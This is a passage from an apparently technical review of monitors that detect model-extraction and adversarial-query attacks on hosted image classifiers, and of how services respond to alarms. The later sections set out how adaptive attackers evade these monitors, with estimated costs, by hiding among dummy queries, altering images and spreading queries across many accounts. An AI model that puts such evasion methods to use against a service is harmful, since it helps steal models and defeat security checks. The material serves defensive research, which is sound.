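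Counting chunks makes the evidence look stronger. Fifteen clients provide 1,800 chunks, and 3/1,800 is less than 0.2%. But a client who sends 6,000 queries has 120 chances to cause an alarm, and

1 − (1 − 0.00167)^120 = 18%.

By the same calculation, false alarms in 0.6% of chunks would affect about half of all clients if they occurred at random. They probably cluster in fewer clients, because PRADA calculates W from a client's whole list of distances, so a client who falls below the threshold tends to stay there. An owner therefore can't work out from a per-chunk rate how many customers will be wrongly flagged. The simulated clients also weren't fully independent, since two clients who each drew 6,000 of the 10,000 MNIST test images would share about 3,600 of them.

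Some later tests are even smaller. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested monitors on text sent to language models. They set thresholds using 16 batches of 50 honest queries and measured false alarms on four more batches. With only four batches, the measured rate must be a multiple of 25%, and even a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of 53% per batch.

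Sometimes the unit of a reported rate is unclear. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues define both the true and the false positive rate as shares of the flagged queries. By that definition the two should add up to 100%, but the paper reports 100% and 28% for one test of Blacklight.

### How many alarms are right

Even an accurately measured false alarm rate can mislead, because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10,000 clients, of whom 10 are attackers, and its monitor detects 95% of attackers and flags 1% of honest clients. It raises 9.5 true alarms on average and about 100 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

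ad / ( ad + (1 − a)f ),

where a is the share of clients who are attackers, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate per client. The table keeps the first two fixed. Its last column uses the rule of three to show how many honest clients would have to pass without an alarm before the owner could be 95% confident that the rate was no higher.

| False alarm rate per client | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Honest clients needed |
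|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 2% | 60 |
| 1% | 100 | 9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% | 30,000 |

The false alarm rate has to be near 0.1% per client for an alarm to be as likely right as wrong. PRADA was tested with 15 clients per classifier, which is far too few to show a rate that low. HODA met that standard with 10,000 simulated clients, but not when their photographs came from another collection. Simulating more clients makes the estimated rate more precise, but only for the kind of client simulated.

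### Honest clients who look like attackers

Many ordinary uses of an image classifier produce the patterns that monitors look for. Examples include road signs filmed from a car, stills from a fixed camera (which can set off Blacklight), and images of unfamiliar classes (which can set off VarDetect). In Lee and colleagues' tests, Blacklight also flagged 97 of 100 CIFAR-10 sequences and 76 of 100 ImageNet sequences, each made by adding noise to a single picture.

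Data augmentation is another likely cause of false alarms. A client may send cropped, rotated or brightened versions of a picture and combine the answers to get a more reliable label. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained their encoder to recognise these changes, so a client who sent enough versions of one picture would probably set off an alarm. A client testing whether the classifier copes with different lighting might shift the colours of a few hundred photographs, as did one of the copying attacks that PRADA detected.

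Benchmarking is even harder to distinguish from an attack. A customer comparing services might send each one a public set of photographs and check the answers. Someone using Knockoff Nets could send the same photographs in the same order. They differ in what they do with the answers, which the owner can't see.

Loosening the threshold to accept such clients can let many attacks through. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight's settings for the best overall accuracy, it stopped flagging camera stills but caught only 53 of 100 attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier and 41 of 100 on the ImageNet one. It had caught all of them with its original settings.

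Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that monitors of this type face a general trade-off. Suppose a monitor converts images into features and flags two images whose features are within a distance τ of each other. If it may wrongly flag at most a share f of honest pairs, then

τ ≤ KM / (1 − f),

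where M is the average distance between honest images and K is the most that the conversion can stretch a distance. Lowering f lowers the limit on τ, and attackers can escape by spacing their queries more widely than τ allows. The formula shows the direction of the effect but says little about its size, since reducing f from 1% to zero lowers the limit by only 1%. The researchers also measured the trade-off for Blacklight and another hashing monitor, using up to a million images. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms.

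The f in this proof is a rate per pair of images, so the false alarm rate per query also depends on how many images the monitor stores. If one honest pair in a million matches by chance and the monitor compares each query with a million stored images, about 63% of honest queries will match at least one of them, assuming the matches are independent.

### Calibrating on the service's own traffic

There seems to be no published test of these monitors on customer logs from a real image service. The experiments simulate honest clients with samples from public collections, sometimes with added camera footage. Researchers working on text have more realistic data. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* takes some of its honest queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

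An image-service owner therefore has to rely on the service's own logs, and can use them like this:

1. Run the monitor for several weeks without acting on its alarms.
2. Divide the clients into two groups, keeping all of a client's queries in the same group.
3. For each client in the first group, record the most suspicious score over the whole period.
4. Choose a threshold that flags an acceptable share of those clients.
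5. Measure the false alarm rate per client on the second group.

The threshold has to be calibrated with the same calculation the monitor performs in use. The text detector flagged only 0.3% of honest windows, although its threshold is the 95th percentile of the differences between pairs of honest batches, which suggests a rate of about 5%. This is probably because the live detector averages each window's differences from 20 reference batches, which makes extreme scores rarer than in the single comparisons used for calibration.

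Thresholds also don't transfer reliably from one kind of data to another. When the same researchers applied PRADA's original procedure to text, it flagged 51.6% of honest clients' query streams and 49.0% of attackers'.

Logs may also contain unnoticed attacks. PRADA's rule is to choose the highest threshold that causes no alarms, so a single attacker in the trial period could pull the threshold below the attack's own score, and PRADA would then accept similar attacks. A percentile is less sensitive to one bad client, but it can also fail. When attack queries made up 1% of the text detector's reference pool, the detector still flagged only 1.1% of honest windows, but its detection rate for windows containing 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% of the pool contaminated, it flagged 62.7% of honest windows and almost none of the windows containing 5% attack queries.

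### When the traffic changes

A threshold may stop being suitable when clients' images change. A new customer might use a different camera, or a software update might change how an app compresses pictures. Changing the classifier can also make the threshold unsuitable, even if the clients' images stay the same. PRADA, for example, compares images that the classifier has given the same label, so retraining the classifier may change which images PRADA compares.

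Pal and colleagues suggest that when the security team judges an alarm false, for instance because traffic has drifted, the owner can add that client's images to VarDetect's training data and retrain it. This should reduce repeated false alarms, but if the team wrongly dismisses a real attack, retraining would train the monitor to accept it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* recommends keeping a trusted set of reference queries, controlling what enters it, and regularly recalibrating the threshold and checking it on recent traffic that wasn't used to set it. An owner could also replay recorded attacks before adopting a new threshold to check that the monitor still catches them.

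### How good the copy is when the alarm comes

The most useful measure for an owner is the quality of the attacker's copy when the alarm is raised, because an attacker who already has a good copy loses little when the owner closes the account. But most papers on these monitors report only detection rates or the number of queries before an alarm.

PRADA usually raises its alarm soon after an attacker moves from natural images to synthetic ones, so Juuti and colleagues use a copy trained on the natural images alone to estimate how good the attacker's copy is at that point. The table compares this copy with one trained using more than 100,000 queries. "Fooling images" is the share of targeted adversarial images made on the copy that also worked on the original classifier.

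| Attack | Agreement at the alarm | Agreement at the end | Fooling images at the alarm | Fooling images at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Jacobian method | 40.0% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| Digits, larger random steps | 82.9% | 97.9% | 6.5% | 39.3% |
| Traffic signs, Jacobian method | 4.8% | 16.9% | 2.4% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs, larger random steps | 32.0% | 47.6% | 16.9% | 84.8% |

For the better digit attack, the alarm comes too late to prevent a fairly good copy but early enough to prevent most of the fooling images. The last row shows how much the threshold can matter. At 0.94, PRADA stops the attack when about 17% of the fooling images work. At 0.87, the threshold that avoids false alarms on honest drivers, it misses the attack, and 85% of the fooling images work.

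Pal and colleagues blocked each attacker when VarDetect raised an alarm, then measured the quality of the resulting copy. With the Jacobian method, blocking reduced the accuracy of a traffic-sign copy from 90.4% to 54.1%. But 68.5% of the adversarial images made with that copy still fooled the original classifier, compared with 80.8% without blocking. For the clothing classifier, this share fell only from 68.7% to 63.1%. An owner worried about adversarial images would therefore gain much less from VarDetect than the drop in the traffic-sign copy's accuracy suggests.

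The alarm itself can depend on copy quality. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed a monitor for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. The monitor trains its own tree on each client's queries and answers, then calculates

100 × (information gain of the client's tree) / (information gain of the owner's tree).

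Information gain measures how much a tree reduces uncertainty about the labels of a set of validation examples by sorting them. The owner might set the threshold at 80, for example, to get a warning when the client's tree provides 80% as much information as the original. This threshold is easier to interpret than a value of W, but it doesn't measure the client's intent. Juuti and colleagues point out that an honest client may also explore much of the input space, and that Kesarwani's team did not measure false alarms.

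Testing a few known attacks before setting the threshold is more practical than training a separate image classifier for every client. Training that many classifiers would take a lot of compute, and an attacker who started from a better public model could have a more accurate copy than the monitor's. The owner can replay each attack, stop it at the alarm, train a copy on the answers received so far and compare it with a copy trained without any queries. The comparison matters because an attacker with a text-to-image model may have a good copy before sending any queries.

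## Refusing to classify, and other responses to an alarm

Because attackers are rare, most alarms may be false, so the owner needs a response that hinders attackers but does little harm to honest clients. An attacker who notices the response can also start to work out what triggered the alarm.

### Refusing the query

The service can return an error for a flagged query and leave the account open. Li, Shan and colleagues chose this response for Blacklight, which compares each query's fingerprint with those of earlier queries from all clients. They tested it on attackers who kept querying after each refusal, up to 100,000 queries. None of the five attacks that search for adversarial images succeeded against any of the four classifiers. Without Blacklight, the median search on CIFAR-10 needed 760 to 6,447 queries, depending on the attack.

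Some of these tests were easy to pass because, in seven of the 20 combinations of attack and classifier, fewer than half of the searches finished within 100,000 queries even with no defense in place.

Refusal works only if the monitor flags nearly all of an attack's queries. An attacker who needs 10,000 answers has to send about 10,200 queries if the service refuses 2% of them at random, and 500,000 if it refuses 98%. The encoder monitor of Chen, Carlini and Wagner flags only a small share of attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of persistent attackers succeeded against it, depending on the attack. The comparison is a little unfair, since they designed their monitor to close accounts.

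Refusals would probably hinder a copying attack much less, because every answer the attacker still receives is a usable training example. In the CINIC-10 experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues, refusing more than three-quarters of the 45,000 queries would have lowered the copy's agreement with the original classifier by only about five points.

An honest client who is refused loses one answer and can try another image. Clients who send video lose more answers, because their similar frames often set off Blacklight.

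A visible refusal shows the attacker which queries the monitor flagged. The attacker can then alter an image until it gets through, or wait. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated an attacker who stopped at each refusal and resumed after Blacklight next cleared its memory. The fastest search needed 1,125 queries but had to wait for 1,092 clearings, which would take three years if the owner cleared the memory daily and about six weeks if hourly.

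### Closing the account

In tests by Chen and colleagues, the boundary attack set off 288 alarms, so it would have used up 288 accounts if each alarm had closed one. The attack's 14,700 queries would cost $22 at Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand. Replacing the closed accounts would add $288 if each new one cost a dollar, but only $29 at ten cents each. Hooda and colleagues report that SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model, but this too is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

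When attackers can easily open new accounts, refusing a query can achieve more than closing the account. An attacker who opens a new account keeps all the earlier answers and continues from the same image. If the monitor stores a separate history for each client, the new account starts with an empty one. A monitor that compares queries from all clients can still recognise the next image, whichever account sends it.

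Closing the account is the response that most harms an honest client, who loses the whole service because of one false alarm. It makes more sense when each client is an identified business with a contract, because the client can't easily open another account and the classifier's owner can ask for an explanation first.

Closing an account also gives the attacker some information about the monitor. Chen and colleagues calculate that a carefully designed probe would reveal about 5.6 bits per account, enough to distinguish about 50 possibilities. To reduce this leak, the owner can delay each closure until the client's total number of queries reaches the next power of two. A client who sends up to a million queries passes only 21 such points, so the timing reveals at most 4.4 bits. However, the delay may give the attacker up to twice as many queries from each account.

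### Giving coarser answers

The owner can keep answering a suspicious client but return only labels. This blocks attacks that need scores, although an attacker may be able to switch to a label-only method that takes more queries.

Withholding probabilities hinders some copying attempts more than others. It ruined Atli and colleagues' copy of a bird classifier but barely affected their copy of a traffic-sign classifier. Attackers can also use methods designed to work from labels alone. Mei and colleagues tested one such method, DFMS, which generates its own query images, against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.3% accuracy, and the copy reached 89.0%.

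An honest client still receives the correct label but can no longer see how confident the classifier was or which class came second. The change is also obvious to an attacker. The owner could disguise it by sending distorted probabilities that keep the same top class, but the attacker can ignore them and train on the labels. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, found this kind of distortion only marginally better than no defence.

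### Giving wrong answers to unfamiliar images

Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed giving false answers instead. Their method judges each image separately and needs no query history:

1. Train the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when it sees unrelated images.
2. Train a second network, f̂, to give wrong answers to the classifier's training images.
3. For each query, find y_max, the highest probability in the classifier's answer.
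4. Return a mixture of the two networks' answers.

The mixing rule is

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ))).

Here f is the real classifier, τ is the confidence threshold, and ν sets how sharply the answer switches from true to false. The researchers set ν to 1,000, which makes the switch abrupt. If τ is 0.90, the answer is more than 99.99% true for an image with a top probability of 0.91 and more than 99.99% false for one with 0.89.

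When an attacker sent unrelated photographs to a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, this method reduced the copy's accuracy to 14.3%. An older method that distorts every answer left the copy at 63.6% for the same loss of accuracy to honest clients, partly because its distorted answers still resembled the true ones. That loss was large, with the classifier's accuracy on honest images falling from 98.2% to 91.1%.

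The method did less well in a later comparison by Mei and colleagues, where it lowered the accuracy of a copied CIFAR-10 classifier only from 87.1% to 77.2% and gave no protection on CIFAR-100.

The false answers are given for the images that are hardest for the classifier, which may include an honest client's blurred or unusual pictures. Losing seven points of accuracy this way is worse than refusing seven images in a hundred, because a client who is refused at least knows to take another picture or ask a person, while one who gets a false answer has no such warning.

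For the same reason, false answers can do more damage to an attacker than refusals. Suppose the monitor detects 60% of the attacker's queries. If the service refuses those queries, the attacker still has a smaller set of correct answers. If it answers them falsely, more than half of the attacker's training labels may be wrong, and the attacker doesn't know which.

An attacker can look for signs of this, for example by sending pictures whose labels they already know. Kariyappa and Qureshi also accept that an answer's confidence may show which network produced it, and suggest adjusting the probabilities so that both networks look equally confident. Li, Shan and colleagues considered misleading answers for Blacklight but chose refusal, because convincing false answers take more computation and record-keeping, and a mistake could give the attacker a valid answer.

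### Giving wrong answers to a suspicious account

Mei and colleagues falsify answers by account rather than by image. While an account's score from their detector, ADD, is above the threshold, the service answers every query from that account with a random label or random probabilities.

They tested this on three copying attacks. One sent photographs from another collection and received probabilities. The other two, DFME and DFMS, generated their own images; DFME received probabilities and DFMS received only labels.

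| Classifier | Accuracy for honest clients, before and after | Copy from photographs, before and after | Copy from DFME, before and after | Copy from DFMS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.25% → 98.97% | 97.2% → 10.2% | 98.9% → 13.2% | 98.0% → 12.7% |
| Clothing | 90.51% → 90.51% | 48.7% → 10.0% | 87.5% → 10.7% | 73.8% → 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.27% → 94.27% | 87.1% → 12.4% | 91.1% → 10.5% | 89.0% → 10.2% |
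| CIFAR-100 | 74.53% → 74.16% | 49.3% → 3.2% | 52.3% → 1.1% | 68.7% → 2.9% |
| Flowers | 88.75% → 88.75% | 82.4% → 6.9% | 64.1% → 5.9% | 67.1% → 5.6% |

The defence reduced the accuracy of every copied model to roughly that of guessing. Mei and colleagues write that accuracy for honest users fell by less than 0.1% in the worst case, but their figures show a loss of 0.37 points on CIFAR-100.

The honest images behind these averages again came from the classifiers' own test sets. The averages are also a poor measure of the effect on a wrongly flagged client. If ADD permanently flagged 1% of honest clients of the CIFAR-10 classifier, average accuracy would fall by only 0.84 points, but for those clients it would drop from 94% to 10% without explanation.

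Random answers are also easy to expose if the service draws a new one each time. With ten classes, an attacker who sends the same image twice has a 90% chance of getting two different labels. The owner can prevent this by calculating the false label from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer.

### Slowing the client down

A rate limit caps how fast a client can send queries. A limit that applies to everyone reveals nothing about the monitor and doesn't affect honest clients who stay below it. But a limit high enough for large customers may not hinder copying at all. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 queries a minute, 10,000 queries for training a copy would take less than six minutes and cost $15, while the label-only attack on LeNet-5 would take more than two years and cost about $3 million.

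*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes slowing down each client according to how much information it has drawn from the classifier. The client has to solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the client looks for an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the client's work, but the server can check the solution with a single hash.

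To set the puzzle's difficulty, the owner trains between 50 and 250 extra classifiers on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. They usually agree about a familiar image. A divided vote suggests that the answer reveals more, so the server adds more to the client's running total. It then compares this total with the one expected from an honest client after the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the puzzle should take time proportional to aˣ, where the researchers set a to 1.0075.

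The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | |
| Attacker with images of the right kind | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Attacker with CIFAR-100 photographs | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker training a generator | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

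The puzzles multiplied the third client's time by 174, but a determined thief could easily spend a day computing or divide the puzzles among several machines. The puzzles barely affected the attacker who had suitable images and used a training method that learns from unlabelled images as well as from the target's answers. That attacker also made the best copy.

Honest clients waited 3% to 23% longer across the three classifiers for which Dziedzic and colleagues give times. A client using a phone might notice the extra work more than one using a server. Clients can also tell from a puzzle's difficulty how suspicious they look, and an attacker could abandon any query whose puzzle was too hard. Someone with many accounts could keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately to prevent this, but they did not test it.

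### Recording evidence

The owner can also answer normally and log the suspicious queries. This does not interrupt honest clients or alert an attacker, and it gives the security team time to investigate. Clients lose some privacy if the service keeps their images longer than it otherwise would.

A record may help the owner prove the theft later. Dziedzic and colleagues describe two other sources of proof. A watermark is a secret pattern that the owner builds into the model or its answers, hoping it will reappear in a copy. Dataset inference tests whether a suspected copy contains knowledge of the owner's private training images. Both require some access to the suspected copy, so neither helps when a thief keeps the copy private or uses it only to prepare adversarial images.

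### Official guidance

Official advice is much less specific than the research. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, lists limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as ways to hinder model extraction. NIST warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around these measures and advises using them with caution. It also notes that differential privacy, which protects individual training records, gives no guarantee against model extraction.

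MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, and it had reached version 2026.07 by this year. In 2024, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, reproduced the wording of its countermeasure AML.M0004, which was to "limit the total number and rate of queries a user can perform". That sentence contains no specific limit or advice on handling a false alarm.

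Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring, altered outputs and access controls as options for commercial providers, and warn that protecting the model can reduce the quality of the service. Google had a query limit in 2019, but a limit on traffic is not evidence that a provider looks for extraction.

### Classifiers that cannot refuse

Some classifiers cannot safely refuse to answer. A car approaching a junction needs to identify the sign in time to brake. Its camera naturally sends a series of similar pictures, so a monitor that refused near-copies could leave the car without an answer when it needed one. Deliberately false answers would be far more dangerous. A medical device that monitors a patient continuously has the same problem, although a device that reads scans might be able to pass a doubtful one to a specialist.

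If the classifier runs inside the product, the owner may be unable to monitor it. Chen and colleagues point out that a defender cannot see an attacker's offline computations. Someone who buys the device can query it without an account, a fee per query or a network connection. The attacker may not need queries, since NIST cites researchers who recovered simple networks from a device's electromagnetic signals. The owner has to protect the hardware instead, and plan for the possibility that an attacker will obtain the weights.

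For a hosted classifier, the choice of response to an alarm depends mainly on how easily an attacker can replace an account and how much harm a missing or wrong answer could do.

| Deployment | Response to an alarm | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Public service with cheap accounts | Refuse the flagged queries, using a memory shared across accounts, and limit everyone's query rate | Relying on account closure |
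| Service for identified businesses | Record the evidence and contact the client, then close the account if the explanation fails | Automatic closure |
| Hosted medical classifier | Withhold the answer openly and refer the image to a specialist | False answers |
| Low-stakes photo tagging | Return labels only, or refuse the flagged queries | False answers, unless tests on real clients show very few false alarms |
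| Free public demonstration | Set a small daily quota and require proof of work | Returning full scores |
| Vehicle or continuously running device | Keep answering, and record the queries if the device can store them | Refusals, delays and false answers |

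## Testing the monitor against attackers who adapt or use many accounts

Most published detection rates come from attacks designed before the monitor existed, so they measure how well it detects attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who has read the paper will act differently, and may practice on their own copy of the monitor, since the code for PRADA, VarDetect and ADD is public.

Juuti and colleagues therefore considered an attacker who knows PRADA's whole algorithm, including the supposedly secret threshold. They followed Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works.

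### What a fair test measures

In a fair test, the attacker knows how the monitor works and has a stated number of queries, accounts and genuine images of the kind the classifier normally receives. Testers should also state which public models the attacker may start from. These resources can partly replace one another. An attacker with many genuine images needs fewer queries, and one with many accounts can get around per-account limits.

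The owner trains the best copy the budget allows, once with the monitor running and once without, and measures each copy's agreement with the target. The monitor's threshold has to be one the service could use in practice, because a monitor that flags half of all honest clients will also stop most attackers.

A detection rate can't replace this measurement. It would count an attacker who avoids every alarm as a failure of the monitor, even if the attacker did so by sending useless queries and gained nothing.

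The test also needs a baseline. An attacker can always send only images that the monitor accepts and train a copy on the classifier's answers. If that copy is nearly as good as one made without a monitor, the monitor provides little protection, whatever its detection rate.

### Hiding among innocent queries

An attacker can dilute suspicious queries with dummy queries sent only to make the account look normal. To evade PRADA, the dummy queries have to fill in the bell curve that the attack distorts. Juuti and colleagues estimated how many each attack would need.

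| Attack | Useful queries | Dummy queries | Extra queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Jacobian method | 1,600 | 14,274 | 890% |
| Digits, larger random steps | 1,600 | 4,764 | 300% |
| Digits, line search | 10,000 | 79,980 | 800% |
| Traffic signs, Jacobian method | 6,680 | 41,160 | 620% |
| Traffic signs, larger random steps | 6,680 | 19,986 | 300% |
| Traffic signs, colour shifts | 6,680 | 39,972 | 600% |
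| Traffic signs, line search | 10,000 | 99,990 | 1,000% |

These are lower limits because the researchers chose suitable distances without making images that would produce them. When they tried to make such images, several simple methods failed, and another became extremely slow after about 50 queries.

The attacks are cheap despite the large percentages. At Google's 2019 price, hiding the most expensive one would raise the bill from $15 to $165. The estimate for larger random steps on traffic signs assumes the stricter threshold of 0.94. At 0.87, PRADA misses that attack even without dummy queries. An attacker who sends natural photographs doesn't need dummy queries either. The table therefore gives the overhead of continuing with an attack that PRADA was designed to catch, and a sensible attacker would switch to another.

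Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect against attackers who mixed their queries with genuine images. When attack queries made up 15% of the total, VarDetect caught every attacker except one, who sent unrelated photographs to the traffic-sign classifier. It caught that attacker at 25%. At 5%, it missed the attackers copying the clothing classifier.

Pal and colleagues conclude that VarDetect multiplies the attacker's queries by between 4 and 6.67. They base this on mixtures in which 25% and 15% of the queries were useful to the attacker, but VarDetect detected both, so an attacker would need a lower percentage to succeed. At 5%, the attacker sends 20 queries for each useful one, and an attack of 100,000 queries becomes one of two million, costing $3,000 at Google's price. The paper gives VarDetect's threshold as 0.25 in the main text but 0.5 in an appendix. An owner who uses 0.25 will also flag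 some honest clients with unfamiliar images.

Yao and colleagues estimated that hiding 50,000 attack queries from FDINet would take 75,025 to 240,634 genuine images, or 150% to 481% extra. (Their table prints higher percentages because it counts the original queries as part of the overhead.) The lowest figure is for a skin-lesion classifier, but an attacker with 75,000 genuine photographs of skin lesions could send those and train on the answers, and would hardly need the other 50,000 queries. The attacker could reuse a smaller set of genuine images, but a second monitor that keeps a record of earlier images would detect the repeats.

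Dilution would matter more for exact extraction, which needs far more queries to begin with. If the label-only attack on LeNet-5 needed 300% more queries, its total would rise from two billion to eight billion, and its cost at Google's 2016 price from about $1 million to $4 million. Nobody seems to have tested whether that attack would need a similar overhead.

### What the attacker gets for the trouble

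Mei and colleagues come closest to a fair test, because they trained copies of the classifier as well as counting alarms. Their attacker has a few genuine images and spreads them evenly among many unrelated photographs, hoping each window of queries will look normal to ADD. The researchers compared three copies: one trained on all the answers with no monitor, one trained on all the answers while ADD gave random labels to suspicious accounts, and one trained on the genuine images alone.

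| Classifier | Genuine images | All queries, no monitor | All queries, with ADD | Genuine images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 98.7% | 10.8% | 91.9% |
| Clothing | 600 | 81.0% | 13.7% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.4% | 11.0% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.4% | 27.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.7% | 14.0% | 33.2% |
| Flowers | 500 | 85.9% | 12.4% | 51.8% |

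Mei and colleagues count this as a success for ADD because mixing left the attacker with a worse copy than the genuine images alone would have given. That is a reasonable test of the mixing attack, but an attacker who knows about ADD would send only the genuine images. The protection ADD provides is therefore the difference between the third column and the last. It is large for an attacker with 500 CIFAR-10 images, whose copy falls from 87.4% accuracy to 36.3%, but for one with 600 handwritten digits the drop is only seven points.

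The values in the last column may also be too low for an attacker who starts from a pretrained model, which helps most when images are scarce. Mei and colleagues used at most one genuine image for every ten unrelated ones, reasoning that attackers have little suitable data. The test therefore doesn't cover an attacker with 45,000 photographs of the right classes.

A long window gives more reliable statistics, but it also lets one genuine image offset more of its suspicious neighbours. Mei and colleagues therefore recommend short windows, and used windows of 16 or 32 queries.

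### Altering the images

An attacker can also try to change each image until the monitor no longer flags it. Pal and colleagues gave an attacker full access to VarDetect's encoder and used a program to adjust an image's pixels step by step, moving its code towards the codes of the training images. In tests on handwritten digits, with five step sizes and up to 5,000 steps, VarDetect still detected every version.

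This is weaker evidence than it seems. The program had no limit on how far it could change an image, so in principle it could have turned any attack image into a normal digit, which VarDetect would have accepted. The program's failure shows that its search method was poor, and a better one might succeed. Pal and colleagues cite earlier work in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images.

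Yao and colleagues had more success evading their own monitor, FDINet. Their attacker had some of the target's training images and a public network, and altered each query so that its features in that network resembled those of a training image. When the attacker used Knockoff Nets to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, the alterations reduced the share of query windows that FDINet detected from 80% to 51% or 32%, depending on the public network. For a skin-lesion classifier, the share fell from 89% to 56% or 64%. The alterations gave little or no benefit to attacks that use generators or Jacobian steps.

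The paper calls this drop from 80% to 32% a slight decrease, which is hard to accept. It also doesn't report the accuracy of copies trained on the altered images. The alterations may have made the classifier's answers less useful, so it's unclear how much the attacker gained.

In 2023, researchers showed that attackers searching for adversarial images could evade the published similarity monitors by adapting to the monitors' responses. Li, Zhang and colleagues later found that adapted searches succeeded 77.6% of the time against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA, another monitor that compares fingerprints. The rate was 4.1% against their own monitor, which judges whole families of related queries. They designed it with this kind of attack in mind, so it still needs to be tested by someone trying to beat it. None of these figures covers attempts to copy a classifier.

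### Catching near-copies without catching honest clients

Hooda and colleagues also worked out how the size of the attacker's changes affects the trade-off between detection and false alarms. They began with a simple monitor that rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number and flags a query if all its rounded values match those of an earlier query.

Suppose the attacker starts from an image and adds a random change to every value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation β. The monitor has the best chance if the original values lie exactly on whole numbers. Then the probability that none of them rounds differently after the change is

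q = (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. If the monitor wrongly matches a share f of honest images, its detection rate can be at most

q + f − qf.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With β = 0.125, q is 82%, and a monitor that wrongly matches 1% of honest images could detect at most about 83% of the attacker's queries. With β = 0.15, q is 7% and the limit drops to 8%. To make a 50% detection rate possible at β = 0.15, the owner would have to accept false matches for 46% of honest images.

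(Hooda and colleagues print a weaker limit. They use the probability that every value rounds differently, although their argument needs only one to do so. Their version is still true, but it allows almost any detection rate for an image with thousands of values.)

Real monitors tolerate some differences between images. For these, the researchers turned their limit on the matching threshold into a limit on detection. If δ is the attacker's change, the detection rate is at most

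Pr[ ‖δ‖ ≤ (K/k) × M / (1 − f) ].

As before, M is the average distance between honest images, f is the share of honest pairs wrongly matched, and K is the largest factor by which the monitor's features stretch a distance. The new term, k, is the smallest such factor. Since K is at least k, the limit has little effect until the attacker's changes are about as large as the distance between two unrelated honest images.

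A search for an adversarial image uses much smaller changes, so the theorem does not rule out a monitor that catches nearly all such searches. But when an attacker copies a model using natural photographs, two of those photographs are typically about as far apart as two from honest clients, so any rule that flags them for being close will flag honest clients about as often.

In experiments on Blacklight and PIHA, catching the same share of attack queries caused more false alarms when the random changes were larger. PIHA did better than Blacklight on small images, but both did poorly on ImageNet photographs once the changes grew.

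### One memory for each account, or one for all

An attacker can spread queries across many accounts so that each account's history is too short for a monitor to assess. Juuti and colleagues accept that this defeats PRADA. VarDetect and HODA usually assess a client only after 100 queries, so an attacker would need 102 accounts to send 10,000 photographs while keeping each account below that number. This adds about $10 to the cost if an account costs ten cents. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 suitable photographs were enough to make a fairly close copy of the classifier.

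ADD needs fewer queries to detect an attack, so the attacker has to spread queries over more accounts. At 15 queries each, the same photographs would take 667 accounts and cost about $67 extra. Mei and colleagues say an attacker would need thousands of accounts, but they assume Knockoff Nets takes six million queries, when it used no more than 60,000 in their own experiments. ADD also fills each new account's window with training images so that honest newcomers don't set off an alarm, which makes an attacker's new accounts less likely to set one off too.

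Blacklight and the provenance monitor each keep one memory for all accounts. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can change accounts at almost no cost.

| | Memory for each account | Memory shared by all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies split among accounts | Missed if each history is too short | Still matched |
| Different natural photographs split among accounts | Missed if each history is too short | Missed by a similarity test |
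| Chance matches between honest clients | Cannot occur | More likely as the memory grows |
| What an alarm points to | One account | One query, or a group of accounts |
| Privacy | Each client's data stays separate | A refusal may show that someone else sent a similar image |

A shared memory is therefore the better choice against weight recovery and adversarial-image searches, which depend on near-copies. It is much less effective against copying the classifier with photographs.

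Yao and colleagues tried instead to connect the accounts by how they queried. They reasoned that two accounts running the same attack should produce similar distances inside the classifier. They simulated a service with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them colluding, and used a statistical test to compare the average distances for each pair. They report over 91% accuracy at identifying colluding accounts.

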